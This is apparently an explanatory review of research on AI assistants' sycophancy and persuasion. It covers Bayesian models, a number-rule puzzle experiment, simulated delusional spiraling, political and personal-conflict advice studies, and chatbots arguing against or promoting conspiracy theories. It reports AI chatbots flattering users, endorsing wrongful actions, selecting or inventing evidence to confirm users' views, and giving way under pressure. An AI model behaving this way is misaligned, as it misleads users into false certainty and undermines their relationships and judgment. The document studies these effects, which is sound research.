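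Comparing paired answers shows whether an assistant treats the two sides alike, but not whether either user hears both. Suppose Anna asks for the case for rent control and Ben asks for the case against it. If each gets an equally well-argued, one-sided essay, the assistant has been even-handed, but neither user has read the other side's arguments. To detect this, a test must also score whether each answer acknowledges opposing arguments. That scoring is a problem too, because someone may have a good reason to ask for only one side's case, such as preparing for a debate.

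Both companies' tests vary the prompt but not the user, and each consists of a single question and answer, so they can miss tailoring that builds up over a conversation or comes from memory. Neither the Model Spec nor Anthropic's account of its test specifies how an assistant should treat a user whose politics it has inferred. A company could test for such tailoring by running the same conversation with users of different politics and publishing, for each topic, how often the model answers each group and how much its position changes.

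The test would need to be repeated with every new model. Researchers had run the scripts from the six-model audit on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before they tested Grok 4.3. If answers that took no position are scored as neutral, Grok's average position on abortion barely changed between the two versions, from 5.1 to 4.7. But Grok 3 adapted to users on both sides, while Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives. Researchers could make this comparison only because they had saved the earlier conversations, as Grok 3 is no longer available to test.

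## Models and experiments on assistants that agree with the user

To find out how an assistant's agreement affects people like Ben, researchers have used mathematical models of users who reason perfectly, and experiments in which people talk to chatbots that agree or disagree with them. The models help to test whether wishful thinking alone explains users' mistakes, because it can't explain a mistake by someone who reasons perfectly.

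### How agreement can raise confidence without adding information

Suppose Ben thinks there is a 0.7 probability that rent control would reduce the number of homes for rent. He tells an assistant so, and it agrees. He believes that it gets such questions right 80% of the time, so it would agree with probability 0.8 if he is right and 0.2 if he is wrong. By Bayes' rule, his new probability should be

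(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.90.

If he asks again, treats the second answer as separate evidence and gets the same reply, he moves to about 0.97.

Suppose the assistant agrees with everyone. It agrees whether Ben is right or wrong, so both 0.8 and 0.2 become 1, and the formula gives 0.7. If he knows this, he stays at 0.7 however many times he asks, but if he doesn't, he becomes almost certain without learning anything.

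An adviser who really was right 80% of the time would sometimes disagree. Ben should expect a 62% chance of an agreement that raises his probability to 0.90, and a 38% chance of a disagreement that lowers it to 0.37. Weighted by their chances, these average to the 0.7 he started with. An assistant that always agrees never disagrees to offset this rise, but a trusting user still reacts to each agreement as if the assistant might have disagreed.

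Many people will suspect flattery without being sure of it. If Ben thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant always agrees, one agreement raises his confidence to 0.78 and a second raises it to 0.79. After that, the unbroken agreement starts to make him suspicious, and by the tenth his confidence is back down to 0.72.

### Examples chosen to fit a guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, apply similar reasoning to an assistant that supplies examples instead of verdicts. In their model, a user forms a hypothesis from some evidence and shares it with the assistant. An unbiased assistant would draw its next example from the real world, but a sycophantic one draws it from an imaginary world in which the hypothesis is true. The user doesn't know this and treats the example as ordinary evidence.

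The model assumes that users voice each hypothesis as often as they believe it, so someone at 0.7 would say "this policy works" 70% of the time. Taken together, the examples they get back then match what they already expected, and they learn nothing on average:

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Here h is any hypothesis, d₀ is the evidence the user began with, d₁ is the assistant's example, and E is the average over everything the user might say and the assistant might reply.

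Individual users' beliefs do change, though. If 100 people start out 70% confident that the policy works and keep talking to such an assistant, about 70 will become nearly certain that it works and about 30 nearly certain that it doesn't, whatever the truth is. With unbiased examples, nearly all of them would eventually reach the right answer.

Batista and Griffiths tested this with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. People see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. In the original, many guessed a rule like "even numbers increasing by 2" and tested it with sequences that fitted, such as 8-10-12. These sequences also fitted the real rule, which was just "increasing numbers", so people became more confident in a rule that was too narrow.

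In the new version, the rule required all three numbers to be even, and a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied the sequences. In each of three rounds, the 557 participants stated their guess at the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. All the groups in the table saw 2-4-6 first.

| What the chatbot showed next | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
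| Sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Its own choice, with no instructions about sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot had about the same effect whether it chose its own responses or was told to confirm every guess. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often. Most of them also failed, but they were much less sure of their wrong answers.

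A fifth group used a chatbot that had instructions to praise them and make them feel intelligent, but none about sequences. Of this group, 11.8% found the rule, so the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than flattery.

The difference in discovery rates between people shown sequences that fitted their guess and people shown sequences that contradicted it could be due to chance, but the difference in their confidence could not. About 16% of the random group and 2% of the group whose guesses were confirmed never gave a final confidence rating, which may have distorted the comparison between them. It is also debatable whether GPT-5.1 was being sycophantic. Batista and Griffiths point out that a model may treat a stated guess as a request to verify it, although the effect on the person guessing is the same either way.

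People doing the puzzle had no reason to care which rule was right and no other source to consult, but someone asking about rent control has already heard arguments about it and may hear more from other people.

### Simulated conversations that end in false certainty

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) model a more extreme outcome in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. After long conversations with chatbots, some people have become convinced of outlandish things, for example that they have made a fundamental mathematical discovery. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases.

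The simulated user begins undecided between two answers, one of which is true. In each of up to 100 rounds, the user voices one answer, choosing each in proportion to how strongly they currently believe it. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just voiced, making something up if necessary.

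A user who believes the chatbot is impartial becomes 99% sure of the false answer once reports supporting it outnumber those supporting the true answer by 12. With an impartial chatbot, this would happen to fewer than one user in 100. With one that is always sycophantic, it happens to half of users, because its reports contain no information about the truth and the outcome depends on what the user happened to say first. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, false certainty was significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

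Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. One was to stop the chatbot from making things up. This reduced false certainty but didn't eliminate it, since a chatbot can mislead by choosing which true facts to report. At least one of the two pieces of evidence supports the false answer 64% of the time, so a sycophantic chatbot can report evidence for the false answer that often. An impartial chatbot would do so only 40% of the time.

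The other remedy was to warn the user, who then tried to work out how sycophantic the chatbot was while answering the question. This helped a great deal, but when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, false certainty was still more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, users noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot. With both remedies, the risk was lower than for unwarned users but didn't disappear. Warned users were more vulnerable to a sycophantic chatbot that kept to the facts than to one that invented them, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect.

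This work is a set of simulations, with 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy, although United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* calls it a formal mathematical proof. The simulations show that an ideal reasoner can spiral under these assumptions, but they can't show how often real people do.

The model's most important assumption is that the chatbot is the user's only source of information. An occasional look at independent evidence would correct many of these users' beliefs. The model also leaves out the ways real people fall short of ideal reasoning, such as forgetting inconvenient facts or wanting a belief to be true.

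Chandra and colleagues suggest, based on a benchmark called SycEval, that 50% to 70% of replies from leading models are sycophantic. That is probably too high for this purpose, because SycEval also counts cases in which a model gives in to a user who is right, as Iyer (2025) explains in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*. SycEval's overall rate was 58%, but according to Batista and Griffiths, models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only about 15% of cases. In the simulations, a rate of 15% would still raise the risk for a trusting user, though by much less than a rate of 50% to 70%.

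### Political conversations with agreeing and disagreeing chatbots

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested chatbots' agreement with users on political issues in three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed it to validate one group's views on gun control and to question another's. A third group discussed gun control with the default GPT-4o, and a control group talked to it about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

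Iyer reported that the agreeing chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and increased their certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeing chatbot reduced extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group, and also reduced certainty. These effects are small, but each followed a single brief conversation. The experiments don't show whether the changes would fade or build up over months of use.

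People enjoyed the agreeing chatbot more and preferred it when they had a choice. They considered it unbiased and the disagreeing one highly biased. Both had instructions to take a side, so people noticed bias only when it went against them. After talking to the agreeing chatbot, they rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

The third experiment separated two things that an agreeable chatbot does, telling people they are right and giving them facts that support their side. Some participants talked to chatbots that used facts to agree or disagree with them, and others to chatbots that did so without facts. People's attitudes ended up more extreme after agreement than after disagreement when the chatbots used facts, but there was no such difference when they didn't. Participants' enjoyment came from being told they were right.

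If this holds generally, a warm tone is less of a problem than it seems. An assistant could tell Ben that his worry about shortages is reasonable and then give him the evidence on evictions. Another could make him more extreme without complimenting him, by listing five studies that support him. This fits the simulations, in which true but selected facts were enough to mislead, and the number puzzle, in which the examples mattered more than the praise.

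### Advice about personal conflicts

The largest effects come from a study of quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first used 11,587 prompts from three sources to measure how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

On general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and models appear to have done so about 87% of the time. The article gives the increase as 48%, but its chart shows differences from the human baseline, so this appears to mean 48 percentage points. Models sided with the poster on 51% of posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The human figure was 0% by design, because Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be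 in the wrong. Models also endorsed 47% of a set of problematic actions, some of them deceptive or illegal.

These percentages exclude replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. The median model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 general requests. An assistant that usually avoids a verdict could therefore score as highly sycophantic based on the minority of cases in which it gave one.

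Three experiments with 2,405 people measured how agreeing replies affect users. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute and read one reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat. Afterwards, those who had talked to the agreeing model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who had talked to the disapproving one. They were also 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. Imagined disputes produced a larger difference in how much people felt in the right, at 1.5 to 2 points. In letters to the other person, 75% of people who got disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got agreeing advice.

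None of these experiments had a neutral condition, so nobody knows how much of the gap came from agreement making people surer and how much from disapproval making them doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took a neutral reply as approval.

Agreement probably also has more effect in a quarrel than on a political question. The assistant has heard only one person's account of the quarrel and can't look up what the flatmate would say, whereas it can easily find the tenants' case against Ben. The user's own conduct is at stake, and the user hasn't spent years hearing the other side's arguments on television. A rough comparison supports this, since agreement and disapproval left people about 17% of the scale apart in the live chats about conflicts, but only about 5 percentage points apart in extremity in the political conversations.

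Two findings seem more likely to carry over. Agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, much as an answer to Ben might leave out the tenants' case. Also, the more objective people thought their adviser was, the more its agreement affected them. The optimistic hypothesis relies on an assistant's reputation for neutrality, but that reputation could make a one-sided answer in Ben's favour more convincing than anything in a landlords' newsletter.

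People rated identical advice as less trustworthy when told that an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

### When sycophantic advice brings people closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) reached a more reassuring result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people a series of decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or went straight to the decision.

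The AI was clearly sycophantic. It made 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it and was more agreeable than disagreeable on all 30 tasks. Even so, people who had been leaning in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had not used it. They moved significantly closer, at least by a lenient standard, on 10 of the tasks and further apart on only one. Of 249 researchers who made predictions, 82% thought the advice would push people apart.

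Another group used a version of the assistant instructed to be even more agreeable. Its more sycophantic advice brought people together less, but it didn't drive them significantly further apart than having no advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann think people allow for the slant they are used to. Suppose Ben's assistant normally gives him about five arguments for his view to every three against it. If it gives him four of each on rent control, he can infer that the evidence is less favourable to his view than he thought, even though the answer looks balanced. If they are right, sycophancy misleads people mainly when there is more of it than they expect. Consistent with this, views converged more among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less.

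The assistant also gave people useful information, and chatting with it improved their accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. People with opposite leanings moved closer together when a larger share of the assistant's arguments opposed their leaning and when it stated more facts. Spending longer thinking did not fully explain this.

The result may not extend to firm political views, because participants had formed their leanings only minutes earlier, often about unfamiliar problems, and had no party or public commitment to defend. However, the effect was about the same for moral and non-moral decisions, and for decisions with and without a correct answer. The study still shows that an assistant can favour the user in what it says and yet moderate what the user does. The example of Anna, Ben and Carla raised this only as a hypothetical possibility.

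### What assistants do without instructions to agree

A common objection to the alarming results is that researchers told the chatbots to agree with the user. Ben's assistant has no such instruction, and the results for chatbots without one are mixed.

In the political conversations, ordinary GPT-4o did not make people's views significantly more extreme, which surprised Rathje and colleagues. Conlon and Schwardmann's standard AI brought people's views closer together. But in the number puzzle, GPT-5.1 without special instructions was as bad as a chatbot designed to confirm every guess.

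The difference may come from how much opposing evidence people saw. In the puzzle, they saw only the sequences that the chatbot selected, and a sequence that fits a guess doesn't show that the guess is too narrow. In the economics study, people still saw many arguments against their leaning. On gun control, an assistant will often mention the other side unless told not to, and most Americans know that side's main arguments anyway. An ordinary assistant may therefore be riskiest on obscure questions, where people have a hunch but no other source and least expect the risk.

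Instructions to agree don't always have much effect either, as the British trial on factual claims showed.

For personal conflicts, the objection is weaker. The agreeing model in Cheng and colleagues' live chats endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems did at the time. More recent figures for Claude are lower. In a 2026 report quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic classified 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance as sycophantic, rising to 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and it used a different test, based on whether Claude pushed back and held its position under challenge, so the drop from 51% to 25% can't be read as progress.

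Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. Their standard AI was about as sycophantic as the average model, while their extra-agreeable version was far more sycophantic than any model on the market. Newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

### Whether users reward agreement

Companies that reduce sycophancy could lose users. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones and were 13% more likely to say they would return to the adviser. They often described the agreeing model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Training an assistant on ratings like these would make it more sycophantic.

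Users can't correct for an assistant's bias if they don't notice it, and they can't easily discover it through experience. An assistant that always takes a user's side will seem accurate to that user, as a like-minded newspaper does, because it agrees with what they already believe. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which users who recognised a chatbot's sycophancy sometimes considered it valid or even desirable.

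But people seem to like agreement only up to a point. In Conlon and Schwardmann's economics study, people found the extra-agreeable assistant less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one, which already leaned their way, and were, if anything, less willing to use it again. This is consistent with the other experiments, because Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, and Rathje and colleagues compared a chatbot that took people's side with one that challenged them. People may like an assistant that mostly takes their side, but dislike one that criticizes them or obviously flatters them.

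In 2025, OpenAI's experience fit this pattern when it withdrew an update to ChatGPT after users complained about how sycophantic the chatbot had become. Commercial pressure may therefore keep assistants moderately agreeable rather than make them ever more so. That level of agreement could still be too high, because users judge an answer when they read it and may never find out what it left out. Researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy are now testing how people respond to several levels of sycophancy, which should show more precisely which level they prefer.

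## Experiments on assistants that argue the other side

In experiments, chatbots that argue the other side can have any one of three effects without the others. Suppose Ben asks his assistant about housing shortages, and it makes the tenants' case and defends it when he objects. He might change his mind about rent control, dislike tenants' groups less, or become more willing to hear the case from an actual tenant.

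### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Much of this research began with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which studied people who seemed especially hard to persuade. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their evidence for it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to refute that evidence over three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes on average. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the same model, and everyone in both groups knew they were talking to an AI.

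In the original article, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Their beliefs had not significantly rebounded two months later.

Some psychologists had argued that people hold such beliefs to meet a need, such as a feeling of control, and that facts would do little to change them. The results suggest that many believers had never heard a good answer to their own evidence. The effect was smaller, however, among people with less trust in AI or in institutions, and it was only 5.8 points among those who considered the theory most important to their view of the world.

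*Science* flagged the article in 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. A news release by Phelan says the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and a coding error had added spliced rows to the public dataset. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026 cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190. The main finding, a drop in belief of about 20%, still held after the correction, but the more detailed figures above predate it.

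A later study suggests that an AI's arguments matter as well as its verdict. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations tailored to each person's claim reduced their confidence in it more than simply stating that the claim was wrong did. Tailoring the arguments to people's values worked no better than tailoring the information.

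### Talking people into them

An assistant that can argue people out of a false belief may also be able to argue them into one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot. They told the chatbot to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It changed average belief substantially in both directions, and arguing against the theory was not consistently more effective than arguing for it.

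People also rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative, and they trusted AI more after talking to it. They therefore couldn't rely on their impression of the conversation to tell whether the chatbot had misled them.

Arguing against a theory, however, produced more large changes in belief than arguing for it, and a later correction could undo the effect of the arguments in favour. Conversations against the theory also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while conversations in favour had little effect on them.

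Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 refused almost entirely to promote them. These safeguards would help less with rent control, because an assistant can also mislead people by choosing which true facts to present, as in Chandra and colleagues' simulations.

The participants in these experiments were unsure at the start, unlike the believers in the 2024 study. Someone who firmly rejects a conspiracy theory might be much harder to persuade.

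### Changing views and changing feelings

When people's beliefs change, their dislike of a group sometimes changes too. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports a study, supported by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), in which conversations with a fact-based chatbot weakened antisemitic conspiracy beliefs and also made people more favourable towards Jews. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the beliefs were accusations against Jews. Changes in belief and dislike are less closely linked on ordinary political issues.

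In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) changed participants' feelings but not their views. Each of 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans chose a political issue and wrote down their position. They then had a short conversation with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that played a supporter of their own party or the other party and either agreed or disagreed with them.

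The table compares three of these chatbots with the fourth, which played a member of the participant's own party who agreed with them. Before the conversation, participants rated their own party 47.5 points warmer than the other on a scale from 0 to 100, and placed the two parties 49.5 points apart on their chosen issue.

| Chatbot | Gap in warmth | Perceived gap between the parties | Satisfaction (five-point scale) |
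|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagreed | −3.1 | −4.6 | −0.80 |
| Other party, agreed | −5.3 | −9.6 | −0.28 |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.0 | Little change | −0.71 |

The first two chatbots, which expressed opinions people wouldn't expect from their party, narrowed both gaps in different ways. People felt warmer towards the other party after talking to an opponent who agreed with them, but mainly felt cooler towards their own party after talking to an ally who disagreed. The effect of the disagreeing opponent on warmth is less reliable, because it disappeared when the researchers included only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance.

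None of the chatbots made people's own positions more or less extreme. The chatbot that reduced dislike the most gave people no opposing argument on the issue. Ben might feel warmer towards tenants' groups after chatting with a tenant who shares his doubts about rent control, but he still wouldn't have heard the case for it.

Nearly all the effects had disappeared when 1,627 participants answered a second survey at least four weeks later. The experiment also had no neutral conversation for comparison, so part of the difference could have come from the assistant that agreed with people making them more hostile.

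The way a chatbot disagrees can also affect feelings. *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,035 American adults. One chatbot firmly and directly opposed participants' most polarised view on subjects such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine. Another made similar challenges but acknowledged other views and asked questions. A third discussed something nonpolitical.

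Both opposing versions made people's views less extreme, as the disagreeing chatbot did in Rathje and colleagues' experiments. The more receptive version also made people feel warmer towards those who disagreed with them and more aware that their knowledge might be limited. An assistant that bluntly lists the tenants' arguments might therefore moderate Ben's view without improving his opinion of tenants' groups.

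### Debating a chatbot or discussing with it

Teachers sometimes ask students to argue against their own view, hoping to open their minds. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 527 Americans. The study assigned people to argue either for or against their own view, and most did so with a GPT-5.1 chatbot that took the opposite side. The chatbot either tried to win a debate or looked for common ground in a discussion. A comparison group of 58 people wrote essays alone.

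The side people were assigned to defend determined which arguments they heard from the chatbot. For example, someone who opposes rent control hears the case for it when defending his own view, but if he is assigned to argue for rent control, he hears polished arguments for what he already believes.

People who defended their own view moved 0.20 standard deviations further towards the other side than people who argued against their own view. Their preference for people who shared their view also fell by 0.21 standard deviations more. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people who argued against their own view were discouraged from reconsidering it because they heard an articulate chatbot support it.

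Among people defending their own view, debate and discussion reduced that preference by similar amounts. Among those arguing against their own view, discussion reduced it by 0.26 more than debate did. Changes in people's positions could explain only about 15% of the advantage that defending one's own view had in reducing dislike, so most of that advantage seems to have another cause.

Defending a view against the chatbot clearly moved people's positions more than writing an essay did. It also lowered their support for democratic norms by 0.35 standard deviations. That result needs caution because 44% of people had already given the highest possible score, so their scores could only stay the same or fall.

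When people returned two weeks later to discuss a new topic, their dislike of opponents had risen again. Those who had argued against their own view became slightly better at taking other people's perspectives between the sessions, though this result came from an exploratory analysis. The arguments they had to invent may have stayed with them longer than the ones a chatbot gave them.

### Whether people become readier to talk to an opponent

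People may feel warmer towards the other side without wanting to hear from it. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) tested avoidance directly by letting people get out of a conversation if they accepted something unpleasant instead.

In one experiment, 1,069 Democrats and Republicans chatted with a bot for five minutes. The bot either played a typical member of the other party and discussed immigration, or debated whether cats or dogs are better. Participants then chose between spending three minutes talking with a real member of the other party and spending them reflecting on their own death, and they had to do whichever they chose.

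Of the people who talked to the political bot, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who talked about pets. The result is compatible with a true difference of about 1 to 12 percentage points, so the experiment supports a small increase in willingness but doesn't measure its size precisely.

In the group that talked about pets, 39% preferred thinking about death to talking to an opponent. This may be strong selective avoidance, or some people may dislike live chats with any stranger. The experiment didn't offer a chat with a stranger from their own party, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

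The same problem affects another of the five studies, in which 608 people repeatedly chose between a three-minute conversation about immigration and reflecting on death for varying lengths of time. On average, they found the conversation as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of reflection if the partner was a human opponent, but 5.06 minutes if it was an AI playing one. People may have been avoiding a conversation with a live stranger as much as one with an opponent.

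Those averages are also hard to interpret. Someone who found the human conversation as bad as 9.65 minutes of reflection would choose three minutes of reflection instead, yet most of the pet group in the other study chose the conversation. A minority with very strong aversions may have raised the average. The paper also describes the reflection getting longer after people chose the conversation, which would move it away from the length they found as bad as the conversation. This may only be a mistake in the description, but the simpler choice between two activities is better evidence.

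The bots may have worked partly by correcting mistaken beliefs. In a study of 500 people, Democrats greatly underestimated Republicans' support for environmentally friendly products. Real Republicans averaged 3.7 on a five-point scale. The bot playing a Republican averaged only 3.1, but that was still closer to the real figure than Democrats' guesses were. People whose guesses improved most also tended to warm most towards the other party.

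Most of that warmth faded within a week. In an experiment with 1,104 Democrats, a five-minute chat with the Republican bot raised warmth towards Republicans by almost 10 points out of 100. A week later, the difference was about 1 point and could have been due to chance, though combining two follow-ups suggested that a small effect remained. The researchers checked whether people chose to talk to an opponent, but they did so only right after the chat, so nobody knows whether that willingness lasts.

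Other experiments asked people how willing they were to have future conversations instead of making them choose. Hruschka and Appel's receptive chatbot made people more willing to talk to both AI and humans with opposing opinions. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, reported lower willingness after every conversation except the one with an agreeing chatbot from the person's own party. But they asked about talking to the group that the chatbot represented, and people generally prefer their own party. When the chatbot's party was the same, a disagreeing chatbot lowered willingness by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale compared with an agreeing one, a much smaller effect than the headline comparison suggests.

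### Comparing a chatbot with public deliberation

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, suggest a way to judge whether an assistant's influence is good when people disagree about the right answer. If an assistant changes someone's mind about rent control, for example, the test is whether that person moved in the direction that people tend to move after careful public discussion.

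Their standard is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and let them question competing experts. They then survey the same people again. This standard is appealing because supporters and opponents of a policy can accept the procedure without agreeing in advance on its result. Participants also learn about the issue, and any who change their minds do so for reasons they have considered.

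Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four such polls, held in the United States between 2019 and 2023. Some concerned taxes, energy or voting, and about half concerned AI chatbots. They then had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, about either these topics or travel. They told the models to act as discussion partners rather than to oppose the user.

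Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the deliberative polls. This didn't happen among people who discussed travel with a chatbot, so the shift came from discussing the issues and not just from using one. The six models had very similar effects, even though people rated them quite differently.

But the polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, by an average of 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, while the chatbots had not. The chatbot conversations slightly increased the overall spread of opinions, though not significantly more than conversations about travel did.

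Both findings can be true because an average doesn't measure the distance between people. Suppose Anna scores 2 and Ben 8 on such a scale. If deliberation moves them to 4 and 8, and a chatbot moves them to 3 and 9, the average rises from 5 to 6 both times. The gap between them shrinks from 6 to 4 with deliberation but stays at 6 with the chatbot.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain the difference, but they didn't test this. Another possibility is that people in a deliberative poll receive the same materials and hear one another's objections, while each chatbot user steers a separate conversation.

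A deliberative poll is also an imperfect standard. Experts choose what goes into the briefing materials, polls become outdated as facts change, and the idea comes from a Western liberal tradition that not everyone shares. A model might even have a better influence than a poll, for instance by supplying an important fact that the participants never heard. Hewitt and colleagues therefore advise against training models to match the polls and suggest investigating large differences one by one.

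### Warnings that the assistant is biased

An AI's opposing arguments may persuade people partly because people don't see the AI as an opponent. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested what happens when that impression changes. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing.

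ChatGPT tried to change each person's mind over three rounds and was instructed not to make up evidence. Some people first read a warning that its training data favoured the other party. The strongest version of the warning added true information about political donations and statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photo of him beside a politician from that party.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%. A warning that AI can be biased, but that didn't name a side, had no detectable effect.

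People who saw the strongest warning wrote more to the chatbot and argued back more, which fits the idea that they were defending their side. They also became 0.20 standard deviations less willing to have an AI challenge their opinions again. A company or politician could therefore reduce the influence of a rival's assistant by associating it with a party, even if its answers stayed the same. But most of the persuasive effect remained despite the warning, so people don't need to consider an assistant neutral to learn from it.

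### When the chatbot gives way

An assistant can start by arguing against a user's view and gradually abandon that position. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 266 Americans consider everyday controversies, such as whether schools should require community service. One group read a fixed statement against their view, while the others debated GPT-4o, which was instructed to oppose them.

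People who debated the chatbot changed their positions by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale, not significantly more than those who read the statement. The chatbot's position shifted by 1.2 points, or by 1.5 if it had personal information about the user, though the difference could be due to chance. Without personal information, the gap between person and chatbot roughly halved, from 3.5 points to 1.7, mostly because the chatbot's position had shifted. On average, the chatbot ended closer to neutral and did not adopt the user's view. Participants noticed that the gap had narrowed but underestimated by how much.

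Some of this may be useful. A partner who never concedes can seem unreasonable, and Hruschka and Appel's receptive chatbot had better effects on feelings than the firm one. But if Ben's assistant drops the tenants' strongest argument after he objects twice, he may conclude that he has refuted it.

Models seem to give in less often to user pressure on plain facts. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test in which users kept insisting on a falsehood, such as that a square has five sides. Seven models affirmed the false statement in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses, and some alternated between accepting and rejecting it. A question such as whether rent control is fair doesn't have a fixed answer of this kind.

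### What payment hides

Nearly everything known about chatbots that argue the other side comes from people who were paid to talk to them. Participants in Jiang and colleagues' debates had to spend at least ten minutes and send at least five messages. Outside a study, a user like Ben can close the window after the first unwelcome sentence or tell the assistant to stop arguing.

Participants in Hewitt and colleagues' study had to send only two messages but sent an average of 6.6, and 72% called the conversation enjoyable. However, those chatbots weren't meant to oppose them.

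Zhu and colleagues had more trouble keeping participants. Fewer than 10% of the eligible members of the recruitment platform submitted a response, and about a third of those in the first session didn't complete the second. Women and Republicans were more likely to drop out. The researchers also tested an extra £1 payment for people who had to argue against their own view, and it didn't reduce their dislike of opponents any further. Everyone was already earning about $24 an hour, so the test can't show how many would have argued with the chatbot without pay.

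## Evidence from ordinary use of AI assistants

Outside a study, Ben might spend a month asking his assistant about boilers and tax forms and never mention rent control, which he reads about elsewhere. The assistant's effect on his views on rent control therefore depends on how often the subject comes up, as well as on the content of its answers.

### How often politics comes up

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, a category that includes academic research and help with government services. Only 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for.

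At these rates, someone who has ten conversations a week would touch on politics about once every two weeks and discuss an election once every four or five months. Politics made up a similar share of the median Facebook user's feed in 2020, but people see far more posts in a day than the number of conversations they have with an assistant.

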